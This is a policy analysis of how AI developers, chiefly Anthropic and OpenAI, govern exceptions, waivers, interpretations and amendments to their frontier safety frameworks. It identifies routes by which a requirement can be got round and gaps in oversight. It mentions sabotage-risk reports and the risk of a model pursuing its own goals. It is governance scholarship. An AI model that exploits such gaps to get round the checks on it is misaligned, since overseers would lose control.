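# Who should approve exceptions to an AI developer's safety policy

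## What an exception is and who can approve one

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. For each capability, the policy specifies safeguards that the company must have in place before it trains, uses or releases a model that has it. An exception is any decision to let work proceed without meeting one of those requirements as written.

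Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday. Its policy allows general release of a model this capable in biology only behind a filter (a second AI system that screens the answers), and only after outside testers have tried to get past the filter in every language the product supports. On Monday the testers have finished English and Spanish and need three more weeks for the rest. The product team proposes to release on time and, as a substitute for the missing tests, have trained staff read every conversation about biology in the untested languages until the testers are done. Someone has to approve or reject this proposal, and the sales staff have already promised customers the date.

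A case in August 2026 came close to this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability until it has specified safeguards for that level. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached that level. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter isolation and monitoring while many other jobs stayed paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the company announced that it would revise the framework. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Whether the continued work was an exception depends on whether the new controls were the safeguards the framework called for or a substitute for safeguards OpenAI had yet to specify. OpenAI described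 the controls as a higher security standard, and an outsider would struggle to tell which they were.

### Safety frameworks

Such a policy is generally called a safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The core of a framework is a set of conditional rules. The developer sets thresholds in advance and must apply the matching safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed one. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, treats thresholds as a signal for closer inspection and sometimes for stronger safeguards.

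The procedure for late safeguards is much less settled. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. Ten earned at least half marks for their protocols on ordinary decisions to proceed or stop. But the paper also found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" for steps as weighty as a pause, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The most likely explanation is that companies have written down the normal process for a launch and have thought less about requests for exceptions to it.

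Frameworks began as voluntary promises but are now backed in part by law. California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what will count as a violation. Some developers now keep a second document for their legal duties. OpenAI, for example, has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the European Union, with different definitions of catastrophic risk. No company officer can excuse a breach of the law, so whoever approves an exception has to know which document it affects.

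### Five routes around a requirement

The product team with the Thursday launch can get what it wants in five ways, only one of which looks like a request for permission to break a rule.

**A waiver** is an exception that an authorised person grants openly, in advance and for a named case. Here the approver signs a statement that the testers have not finished, that this model may launch anyway, and that the permission expires in 21 days. By signing, the approver concedes that users and the public will have less protection than the developer promised in its framework.

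**An interim measure** is a substitute safeguard that the approver accepts as giving the same protection until the required one is ready. Here the substitute is the staff who read conversations by hand, and the team claims they will catch what the filter might miss. For a waiver, the approver weighs a known gap in protection against the benefits of going ahead, whereas for an interim measure the approver has to judge whether there is a gap at all. That question is largely technical, and the team asking for the exception has most of the evidence.

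**A favourable reading** settles an ambiguous rule in the team's favour. The invented company's framework uses the term "general release", so someone decides that a launch to paying subscribers is not general. No one signs a waiver, because on this reading no requirement applies. Anthropic (2026) records a mild case in its public log of changes. When the company reviewed its compliance after its first year under its framework, it found that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others it thought better, without amending the policy. It conceded that the text was ambiguous and could be read as requiring an amendment. The same review found that a set of evaluations had come three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said that the extra days had made the tests better, but did not name anyone who had approved the delay. An exception requires a decision, so if nobody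 decided to miss the deadline, the lapse was noncompliance.

**Acceptance of residual risk** comes after the safeguards are in place. Suppose the testers do finish, and report that the filter misses two dangerous requests in a hundred. An executive decides that this is good enough. No safeguard is perfect, so every release involves accepting some risk, and in most cases this is not an exception. It becomes one when the remaining risk is greater than the framework allows, but frameworks seldom give a figure. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that they usually used words like "acceptable" instead of a measurable condition. Under a standard like that, a risk can count as acceptable only because the executive approved it. Executives often also make the marginal risk argument, that the model adds little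 danger because rival models already answer such requests.

**An amendment before the breach** changes the rule itself. If the company deletes the words "in every language the product supports" on Tuesday, Thursday's launch complies in full. The edit can be very small or very large. In May 2025 Anthropic changed one footnote so that its security standard no longer had to cover theft by sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic still summarized its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but the February 2026 rewrite removed that language.

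Many amendments are good-faith corrections, and a framework that nobody could change would soon be useless. Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the 2026 rewrite, came to think that candour about constraints is better than a promise the company would not have kept, and they point out that an escape clause had already made the old promise conditional. Stelling and colleagues contrast that rewrite, which the company explained publicly at length, with revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind that softened commitments without clear justification. One useful test is whether work already under way needed the change in order to proceed. If it did, the amendment acted as a waiver that also covers every later model.

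### Why control of waivers is not enough

Suppose that only the company's board can grant waivers, but a member of the safety staff decides what the framework means. A waiver would require a board meeting and a written admission that a safeguard is missing, and it might attract press coverage. The product lead, who has three days, would need only one conversation to get a favourable interpretation. The request can end up being treated as a question of interpretation even if everyone acts in good faith, and the board may go years without seeing a waiver and conclude that all is well.

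Authority at real companies is divided in a similar way. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board approves amendments, while one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes judgment calls on interpretation. At OpenAI, a staff group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Delegating these decisions makes sense because questions of interpretation come up all the time and a board cannot answer each one. But it also creates a strong incentive to avoid findings that trigger restrictions. Under Anthropic's older framework, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so, as Williams and Freund report, the company had a reason not to declare it.

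In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If it had, the company would have had to write a formal case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model pursued goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but wrote in its log that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised. Two weeks later, its rewritten framework replaced the threshold and removed the commitment to write the formal case. Neither the decision about the threshold nor the change to the framework required a waiver, so asking only who could grant waivers would have missed both.

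### Five powers and four levels

The question of who approves an exception also often combines several powers. In the Thursday case, the product team has the power to propose. It frames the request, picks the substitute and supplies most of the facts. Safety researchers may have the power to advise, which means the decision-maker hears them and can overrule them. The approval right is the power to make the decision. Others are only entitled to be informed, before or after the launch. Someone else may be able to reverse the decision afterward.

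Advisers can gain an effective veto if a decision has to wait until they are ready. OpenAI's framework rules this out by reserving its leadership's right to decide without them. Being informed of an exception gives people little influence unless they can act on it, as can a director with the power to dismiss the chief executive or an employee who is free to speak in public. Whether a decision can be reversed depends heavily on timing. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one after publishing the weights, the files that anyone needs to run a copy. A board that can only reverse decisions therefore has no power in practice over whether a model's weights are released.

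Four levels may hold these powers:

1. *Safety staff*, meaning employees such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.
2. *Executives*, above all the chief executive.
3. *The board or a trust*. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, separate from its shareholders, which elects a majority of the board.
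4. *An outside body*, such as an auditor, a research group that tests models, or a government agency.

A level of authority can have one power over waivers and another over amendments, so readers learn little from a statement like "the board oversees safety" unless they also know which power the board has and whether it applies to waivers or amendments.

### Speed, independence and exposure

Three tests help to compare the possible approvers. The first is speed, the time from request to decision, including the time the approver needs to understand the request. Anthropic's current policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report. That works for a report that appears every three to six months, but it is too slow for an exception requested a few days before a launch.

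People easily overrate speed, because the person asking for an exception is usually the one in a hurry. While a request waits, the safeguard stays in force. Most decisions that cannot wait are decisions to stop. OpenAI, for example, expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Delay can still do harm. A late release may keep a useful security tool from the people who defend networks, and a slow approver teaches teams to stop asking and look for a favourable reading of the policy instead. In September 2026 OpenAI argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of the most advanced kind. Under such a rule, requests for exceptions would come in the middle of training runs as well as before launches, and expensive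 computers would stand idle while teams waited for an answer.

An approver's independence depends on who appoints them, who pays them, who can dismiss them and who supplies their information. People tend to check the appointment and forget the information. A trustee whom no executive can remove will still mostly agree with the product team if they read only that team's summary.

An approver's exposure to commercial pressure is what it stands to gain by approving an exception or lose by refusing one. This overlaps with independence, since an approver whom the chief executive can dismiss may lose a job by refusing. But an approver can be independent in most other respects and still face commercial pressure. A testing firm might be selected by a trust, see every document, and be protected from removal by executives during a review. If most of its income comes from a handful of AI developers,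 though, refusing an exception may lose it the next contract, and its staff will know this without being told. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers say the company should not pick teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on repeat work from Anthropic and similar firms. That wording could still allow a team that depends on them for most of its revenue. A founder who controls a majority of the votes can't be dismissed, but may lose more from a delayed launch than anyone else at the company.

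Independence and exposure also have different remedies. To make an approver more independent, a company can let someone else appoint the approver or give the approver access to its files. To reduce exposure, it has to change what the approver stands to lose by refusing an exception, for example with a fixed contract that runs for several years whatever the approver concludes. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's protocols for the four outside organisations it brought into the company as assessors in November 2026, including conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Such rules can limit what an assessor stands to gain from the company later, but they do not determine who chooses the next assessor.

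## What the developers' written policies say about approval

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both name the people who decide whether a model may launch. Under these policies, the Thursday request would usually need the chief executive's signature. The two companies differ more on what the board can do. Anthropic's board has to approve any change to the policy itself, while OpenAI's chief executive can change the rules and the board can reverse the decision afterwards.

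Anthropic has changed its policy a great deal, so two versions matter. Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025 and applied until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

OpenAI's rules on approval, in an appendix to its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, divide the authority among staff, executives and the board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the rewrite prompted by Astra was under way. On 1 September OpenAI was still rating Astra under the existing framework, and the April 2025 edition appears to be the latest it has published. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for each stage from research to public release and requires a review before a model moves to the next.

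In the table, versions 2.2 and 3.4 are Anthropic's and the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's. "No rule" means the text gives no one the power.

| Power | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises on a launch | Staff, often after the decision; sometimes outside experts | Staff, before the decision; usually outside experts too | Safety Advisory Group |
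| Approves a launch | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two; also the board and trust if a marginal risk argument plays a major role | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Approves a substitute safeguard | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate rule | Chief executive or a delegate, as part of the launch decision |
| Approves a waiver | No rule | No rule; the company reports deviations afterwards | No rule |
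| Interprets unclear wording | Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, on whether the framework covers a model; otherwise no rule |
| Is informed of a launch decision | Board and trust, before the company proceeds | Board and trust, promptly after approval of a risk report | Safety and Security Committee, at no set time |
| Can reverse a decision | No rule | No rule | Board |
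| Amends the policy | Board, consulting the trust | Board, consulting the trust | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

### Ordinary launches

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff who believed that a new model fell well short of the dangerous thresholds set out the evidence in a Capability Report. If they could not show that, they had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that the required protections were in place. Either report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made "the ultimate determination" and settled any questions about deployment. If they decided to launch the model, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward".

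The board and the trust had no vote at this point. The policy also set no minimum notice period, so an email an hour before the launch would have complied. Still, directors who objected would have had a chance to intervene before the model was released.

Under version 3.4, the board is notified after the decision instead of before it. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some that only its staff use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any development or deployment plans that follow from it, then "promptly" send their decision to the board and the trust. Version 3.4 did improve the advice the two officers get, because staff comments on a report now reach them before they decide. Under version 2.2, those comments served mainly to improve later reports, although the officers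 would "likely" ask for comments before deciding on high-stakes issues.

In both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, which suggests that either can block a launch. Neither version has a rule for what happens if the two disagree, or for who appoints and dismisses the officer. Neither expressly lets the board reverse their decisions. A board can normally overrule its chief executive anyway, but an express clause would make it easier for a director to raise the matter.

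The timing of Risk Reports leaves another gap. The company must inform the board and the trust once a report is approved, but most models will come out between reports. For those launches, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, and the company must publish a separate risk analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed. The trust gets regular briefings, but the policy doesn't require anyone to tell the directors about that launch.

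At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI Leadership makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The framework defines OpenAI Leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. It doesn't restrict who that person can be, so in principle theSAG's recommendation could go to the head of the product waiting to launch.

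OpenAI's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. According to the appendix, leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI must record the group's reasoning, and it promises to publish its own reasoning for major launches, with redactions where necessary. Neither commitment clearly requires OpenAI to tell the public if the chief executive rejects the group's advice.

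The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has "visibility into processes", and can review decisions and demand reports. The full board can reverse a decision "where necessary", a written power that Anthropic's directors lack. But the framework does not require anyone to inform the committee before a launch and sets no deadline for doing so afterwards, so the directors may first learn of a decision after the model's release.

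OpenAI's second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, limits the risk an executive can accept. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced it. If OpenAI judges the risk acceptable, it has to record why and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this written justification, as does input from outside experts where available.

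The two OpenAI documents also cover different harms. The Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An accident in which a model materially contributed to 300 deaths would meet only the second threshold.

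### Waivers and substitute safeguards

None of the three texts in the table has a procedure for a waiver. The closest provision was in Anthropic's version 2.2, for the case where a model needed the company's ASL-3 protections and they were not ready. (ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3. It is a set of safeguards against misuse and theft, required among other things for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons.)

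In that case the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" and were faster or simpler to set up. If no such measure would work, the company had to withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights. Nobody could approve less protection. According to the policy, withdrawal or deletion "should rarely be necessary" because interim measures were available.

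The clause's examples were blocking certain answers, switching to a less capable model in one domain, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. For the Thursday launch, refusing all biology questions in the untested languages would easily fit the clause. The product team's proposal to have trained staff read the conversations fits less well. Staff may see a dangerous answer only after the user has it, so they would be detecting some of the harm that the filter was supposed to prevent. An approver who took "the same level of assurance" seriously would probably have told the team to refuse the biology questions instead, even though customers would like that less.

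Under a footnote in the text, the company chooses, among the options that meet the safety criteria, the one that changes the customer experience least. Similarly, under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Both instructions are reasonable when the options are equally safe. When nobody is sure that they are, as with the staff readers, these instructions could tilt a close decision toward the team that wants to launch.

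The procedure for interim measures was also lighter than the one for ordinary launches. The two officers had to share their plan with the board and the trust, but the clause lacked the words "before moving forward", so it did not require them to notify the directors in advance, as they had to for a launch with every safeguard in place. The omission was probably a drafting mistake. Interim measures also had no expiry date. They lasted until the full safeguards were ready, whereas the full safeguards needed fresh approval at least once a year.

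Version 2.2 was stricter about training. If a model in training became as capable as one that required the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic had to pause training until it met the standard, and the clause did not mention substitutes.

Version 3.4 has no clause on interim measures, largely because it has fewer fixed requirements that such measures could replace. Anthropic now describes its safeguards in each Risk Report, and promises either to keep to the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. For ongoing changes, "as opposed to temporary" ones, it should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that they do not significantly increase the risk.

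The missing language tests on the Thursday model are a temporary deviation, since they will take three weeks. Under version 3.4, the company could launch and disclose the gap in its next Risk Report, which might be almost six months away and would have to discuss how the gap had affected overall risk. The policy doesn't name anyone who must approve a deviation beforehand, and the people who approved it will probably also help decide whether it was noteworthy. Anthropic makes a firmer promise to keep protections at least as robust as ASL-3 for models that could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons. If the missing tests left the filter weaker than that, the launch would break the promise, and the policy has no procedure for permitting it.

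OpenAI needs fewer exceptions because its framework prescribes results more than particular safeguards. A model at the "High" level, one step below Critical, must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI lists possible safeguards against misuse in an appendix, but explains that the list is not a checklist. The Thursday team would describe its staff readers in a Safeguards Report, the advisory group would judge the whole package, and the chief executive would decide. The group can recommend different launch conditions or ask for more tests. But if everyone found the package good enough, OpenAI would have replaced the tests with human readers without making an exception to its policy.

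Two of OpenAI's rules are less flexible. It requires a list of security practices for High models, and it must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards for that level. The framework has no procedure for continuing development during the halt, and it separately requires enough protection during development. But it doesn't assign anyone to specify the safeguards. Presumably the usual process applies, in which the advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides. The chief executive, who has the strongest reason to restart development, would then also decide which safeguards must be in place first.

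### Unclear wording

Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive where wording was "unintentionally ambiguous", and would aim to clarify it in the next update. The footnote did not settle whose reading would prevail if the two differed, so a team could take its question to whichever seemed more sympathetic. The promise to clarify was still useful because updates needed the board's approval. If the company kept that promise, the directors would eventually see that the wording had been in doubt and could reject the reading Anthropic had adopted.

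Version 3.4 leaves judgment calls on interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer alone and drops the footnote that contained the commitment to clarify. Having one interpreter should make interpretations more consistent, but the officer does not have to report them to the board or keep a public list of them. For example, if the officer decides that a launch to paying subscribers is not a "general release", the policy doesn't require telling anyone outside the conversation.

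A colleague who thinks the reading is wrong can report it as possible noncompliance. Anthropic strengthened this channel in the rewrite. Under version 2.2, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer's own conduct could go separately to the board. Staff can now also choose an executive who does not report to that officer, and if the report is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of confirmed reports that involve a material safety risk. A disputed reading can therefore reach the directors within about three months if someone reports it.

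OpenAI's framework covers a new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A version derived from a model below the High level ordinarily needs no further safeguards, unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. When coverage is ambiguous, the Safety Advisory Group makes "the final determination". This is one of the few decisions that the framework gives to staff outright. That is sensible, because a model outside the framework gets none of the later reviews, and a team in a hurry would therefore benefit most from reading the framework as not covering its model.

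Another clause, which lets leadership make decisions without the group's participation, may limit that authority. Read broadly, it would also let the chief executive decide coverage. The framework does not specify which clause takes priority, and it has no general rule on who interprets phrases such as "sufficiently minimize".

### Amendments

If the Thursday company used either version of Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to propose deleting the words "in every language the product supports", and the board would have to approve the change in consultation with the trust. The trust has no vote on amendments, and neither version sets out what happens if the trust objects.

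Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish a new text before any changes took effect. Version 3.4 allows it to publish the text on the day the changes take effect. Neither version required a waiting period, so the practical difference is perhaps a day. But the current rule would let the board approve an amendment one evening and the company publish it the next morning, a few minutes before a launch that depended on it. Both versions require a public log of changes, so outsiders can at least compare the dates.

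A larger change is that the board now controls less of the detail about safeguards. Version 2.2 contained the detailed criteria for ASL-3, so weakening one of them meant amending the policy, which required a board vote. In version 3.4, much of the detail is in the Risk Reports and in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic can revise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Reports, and the policy has no rule on who approves changes to the Roadmap. Anthropic says it will strive not to lower goals merely because it has missed them, and it has to report changes. But it could now alter a safeguard that used to need a board vote by changing its practice and describing the change later.

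OpenAI has no separate procedure for amendments. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI handles "according to the standard decision-making process", so the chief executive or a delegate decides and the board may reverse the decision. The officer who can accept the risk of one launch can therefore also change the rule for every launch, without needing higher approval. At Anthropic, an amendment must go to the board, so an executive who finds a requirement inconvenient has some reason to look first for a more permissive interpretation or a deviation. OpenAI's framework has no rule on when the company must publish a change, although the April 2025 edition includes a log of changes.

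### Urgent decisions

Of the two developers, only OpenAI has a fast-track clause. It covers rare cases where a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for instance because new evidence has changed the company's understanding of a model's safety. OpenAI can then ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate with leadership on an immediate response.

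The clause is for responding to danger, so a promise to customers would not qualify. But the product team would hardly need it, because leadership can always decide without the advisory group. The chief executive could approve Thursday's launch on Monday afternoon, and no clause requires the group to review the decision afterward. A rule that the group must review such decisions within, say, a week would still let leadership act quickly but make it harder to skip the group routinely.

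Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required internal procedures for emergencies, such as pausing training or restricting access to a model after a serious failure of its safeguards. Version 3.4 contains no equivalent commitment. Neither version has a faster process for approving exceptions. The ordinary process can still be quick because two officers decide, except where the board and the trust have to approve.

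### When rivals have weaker safeguards

Both companies' policies have clauses that apply when competitors behave less carefully. These clauses are short but important, because they can loosen a requirement for a whole class of models at once.

Williams and Freund recount that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The policy allowed any loosening only in an "extreme emergency".

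By version 2.2 the condition was broader. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause set no limit on how far the safeguards could be lowered. It was a footnote to the rule on policy changes, so lowering them would presumably have needed the board's approval.

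The 2026 rewrite made rivals' behaviour part of the policy's basic design. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. The argument is serious, since a pause that only gives the lead to a less careful developer may well increase the danger. But any developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and the company making it also judges how careful those rivals are.

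Perhaps for that reason, version 3.4 requires higher approval for marginal risk arguments than for anything else except amendments. If such an argument "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is the only case in which the trust must approve a decision to proceed. If Anthropic finds that the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead even partly by comparison with rivals, it must compare their capabilities and safeguards with its own in the report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

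The word "major" is the weak point, because the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. That decision probably goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be enough. Executives may also be able to keep the argument's role minor without being dishonest. The ordinary test in a Risk Report is whether benefits justify the risks, and a company could cite the benefit of keeping a careful developer at the frontier. That is largely a claim about rivals, but the report would present it as a benefit.

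Anthropic's policy already has a better rule for another decision. A Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges that it is. If the same rule applied to marginal risk, the board or the trust could claim the decision for itself. The policy should also cover launches between Risk Reports. The present clause requires approval of a report, and it is unclear whether a launch in March that relies on the same argument would have to wait for a report due in May.

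OpenAI's clause applies when another developer has released or developed a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

1. It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

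Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model with a filter that stops 60%. The third condition requires OpenAI to stay above the rival, so it would let OpenAI go down to 61%. Only the first condition could prevent this, and OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met. A weaker filter at OpenAI might seem to add little danger, since a determined attacker could use the rival's model. One benefit of the third condition is that OpenAI would presumably have to tighten its filter again if the rival improved its own.

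OpenAI's clause doesn't name an approver, so the usual process seems to apply, in which the chief executive decides and the board can reverse the decision. The clause limits how far OpenAI may weaken its safeguards but leaves the decision at the usual level. Anthropic moves the decision up to the board and the trust but sets no comparable limit. A policy could easily include both protections.

OpenAI's framework also leaves a way around its three conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a launch, one factor it considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. Weak safeguards at a rival can therefore help a model pass an ordinary review without any public acknowledgement or comparison of protections. The framework does not specify when taking this factor into account becomes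 an adjustment that must meet the conditions.

In Version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic also promises to be more careful in certain competitive situations. If it has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay its work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. A third promise, to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar, does not require delay. "Highly capable" refers to the policy's threshold for automating AI research, so the two promises to delay would not apply to the Thursday model merely because it was dangerous in biology.

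Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects at the two companies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these scenarios applies and will then have to use its best judgment. Without clear or strong evidence, it has no duty to delay. OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done before it may lower its own requirements, so under that clause it has to keep its safeguards unchanged when it lacks that information.

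## Approval by safety officers and advisory groups

A company could let its safety staff approve exceptions themselves. In the Thursday case, the person running the language tests knows on Monday which tests are missing, how well the filter did in English and Spanish, and how many conversations the staff readers can get through in a day. That person could answer by Monday afternoon, while a chief executive would need a briefing first and a board would need both a briefing and a meeting.

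Detailed knowledge of a safeguard is most useful when the request is for an interim measure. Someone who has spent months attacking the filter may know that most successful attacks take a single message, so staff reviewing messages would usually catch the attacks too late. A two-page summary for the chief executive could easily leave out this detail.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets safety staff approve a launch alone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides jointly with the chief executive, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The evidence on how safety staff would use a power to approve exceptions is therefore indirect, and comes from how Anthropic judged its own lapses and how OpenAI has treated its safety teams.

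### How Anthropic judged its own shortfalls

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and disclosed four shortfalls: late evaluations, replaced autonomy tests, and two problems with the quality of the testing.

Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, which help a model perform at its best. Anthropic's examples were best-of-N, where testers keep the best of several attempts at a task, and chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Leaving these out can make a test greatly underestimate what a model can do. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, a test with a single attempt will usually record a failure. A real attacker can try ten times, and the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

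The other problem was a missing safety margin. The old policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a gap, measured in computing power used for training, between the point where the tests would raise an alarm and the point where a model would be dangerous. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish that gap. It explained that it could not predict the gap confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

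| Shortfall | Anthropic's assessment | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations three days late | The extra time made the tests better | The rule: the interval went from three months to six |
| Autonomy tests replaced without amending the policy | The new tests were stronger | The rule: new wording removed the ambiguity |
| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | Low risk of badly underestimating the model | The practice: Anthropic began tracking such gaps |
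| Safety buffer not established in one domain | Minimal risk for the time being | The rule: the new policy noted the problem |

Anthropic concluded that all four had posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. It also concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track compliance better.

Each of these verdicts is plausible, and Anthropic volunteered the information. Three days out of ninety is trivial, and a deadline that makes staff rush a safety test defeats its purpose. But the company was judging its own work after the fact, and the shortfalls had weakened some of the evidence it relied on. If the tests understated what a model could do, their reassuring results were weaker evidence that the model was safe.

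The rule change made in response to the delay also gave staff three more months, though they had needed only three more days. Longer intervals may well produce better tests, but a three-day waiver would have solved the problem without changing the rule.

### One officer with several jobs

The Responsible Scaling Officer would be the obvious person to grant such a waiver at Anthropic, because the officer already carries out the policy, interprets it and receives complaints about breaches.

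Suppose the Thursday company has an officer with the same duties, who should have made sure that the testers began in time, and they began three weeks late. A waiver would now cover up the officer's own mistake, which a refusal would bring to everyone's attention. A tester who objects to the waiver can file a report, but if it goes to the officer, the officer has to judge their own conduct.

Anthropic has partly addressed this problem by letting staff report to other people. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) analysed an earlier version of the reporting policy and found that it let staff report anonymously through an outside platform and seemed to cover research partners and testing organisations as well as employees. Anthropic's March 2026 update also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. These channels help people who know that something has happened,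 but those who would complain about a waiver agreed between the officer and a product lead may never learn of it.

Keeping the jobs together has some merit. People who build safeguards have to decide almost daily what the policy requires, and if someone else had to answer every such question, the work would slow down and each could blame the other for mistakes. Judging exceptions fits badly with the other jobs, however, because the officer would be judging their own work. The officer could instead write the technical assessment of a proposed exception and leave the approval to someone else, or the company could keep the officer as a judge and have another employee carry out the policy. Anthropic may have intended something like the second arrangement in 2024. According to the website AI Productivity, it was hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling when Jared Kaplan became Responsible Scaling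 Officer.

Kaplan was also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. A chief executive would find it hard to ignore or intimidate a co-founder, so his appointment gave the post authority. But a co-founder normally has a large financial stake in the company, and a chief science officer has an interest in its research reaching the public. A more junior officer might have less to gain from a launch but would be much easier to overrule.

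The post of Responsible Scaling Officer is fairly secure. Anthropic committed to it in the first version of its policy, as Williams and Freund note, and the board would now have to approve an amendment to abolish it, but the policy gives the officer no comparable protection.

### Turnover in OpenAI's safety leadership

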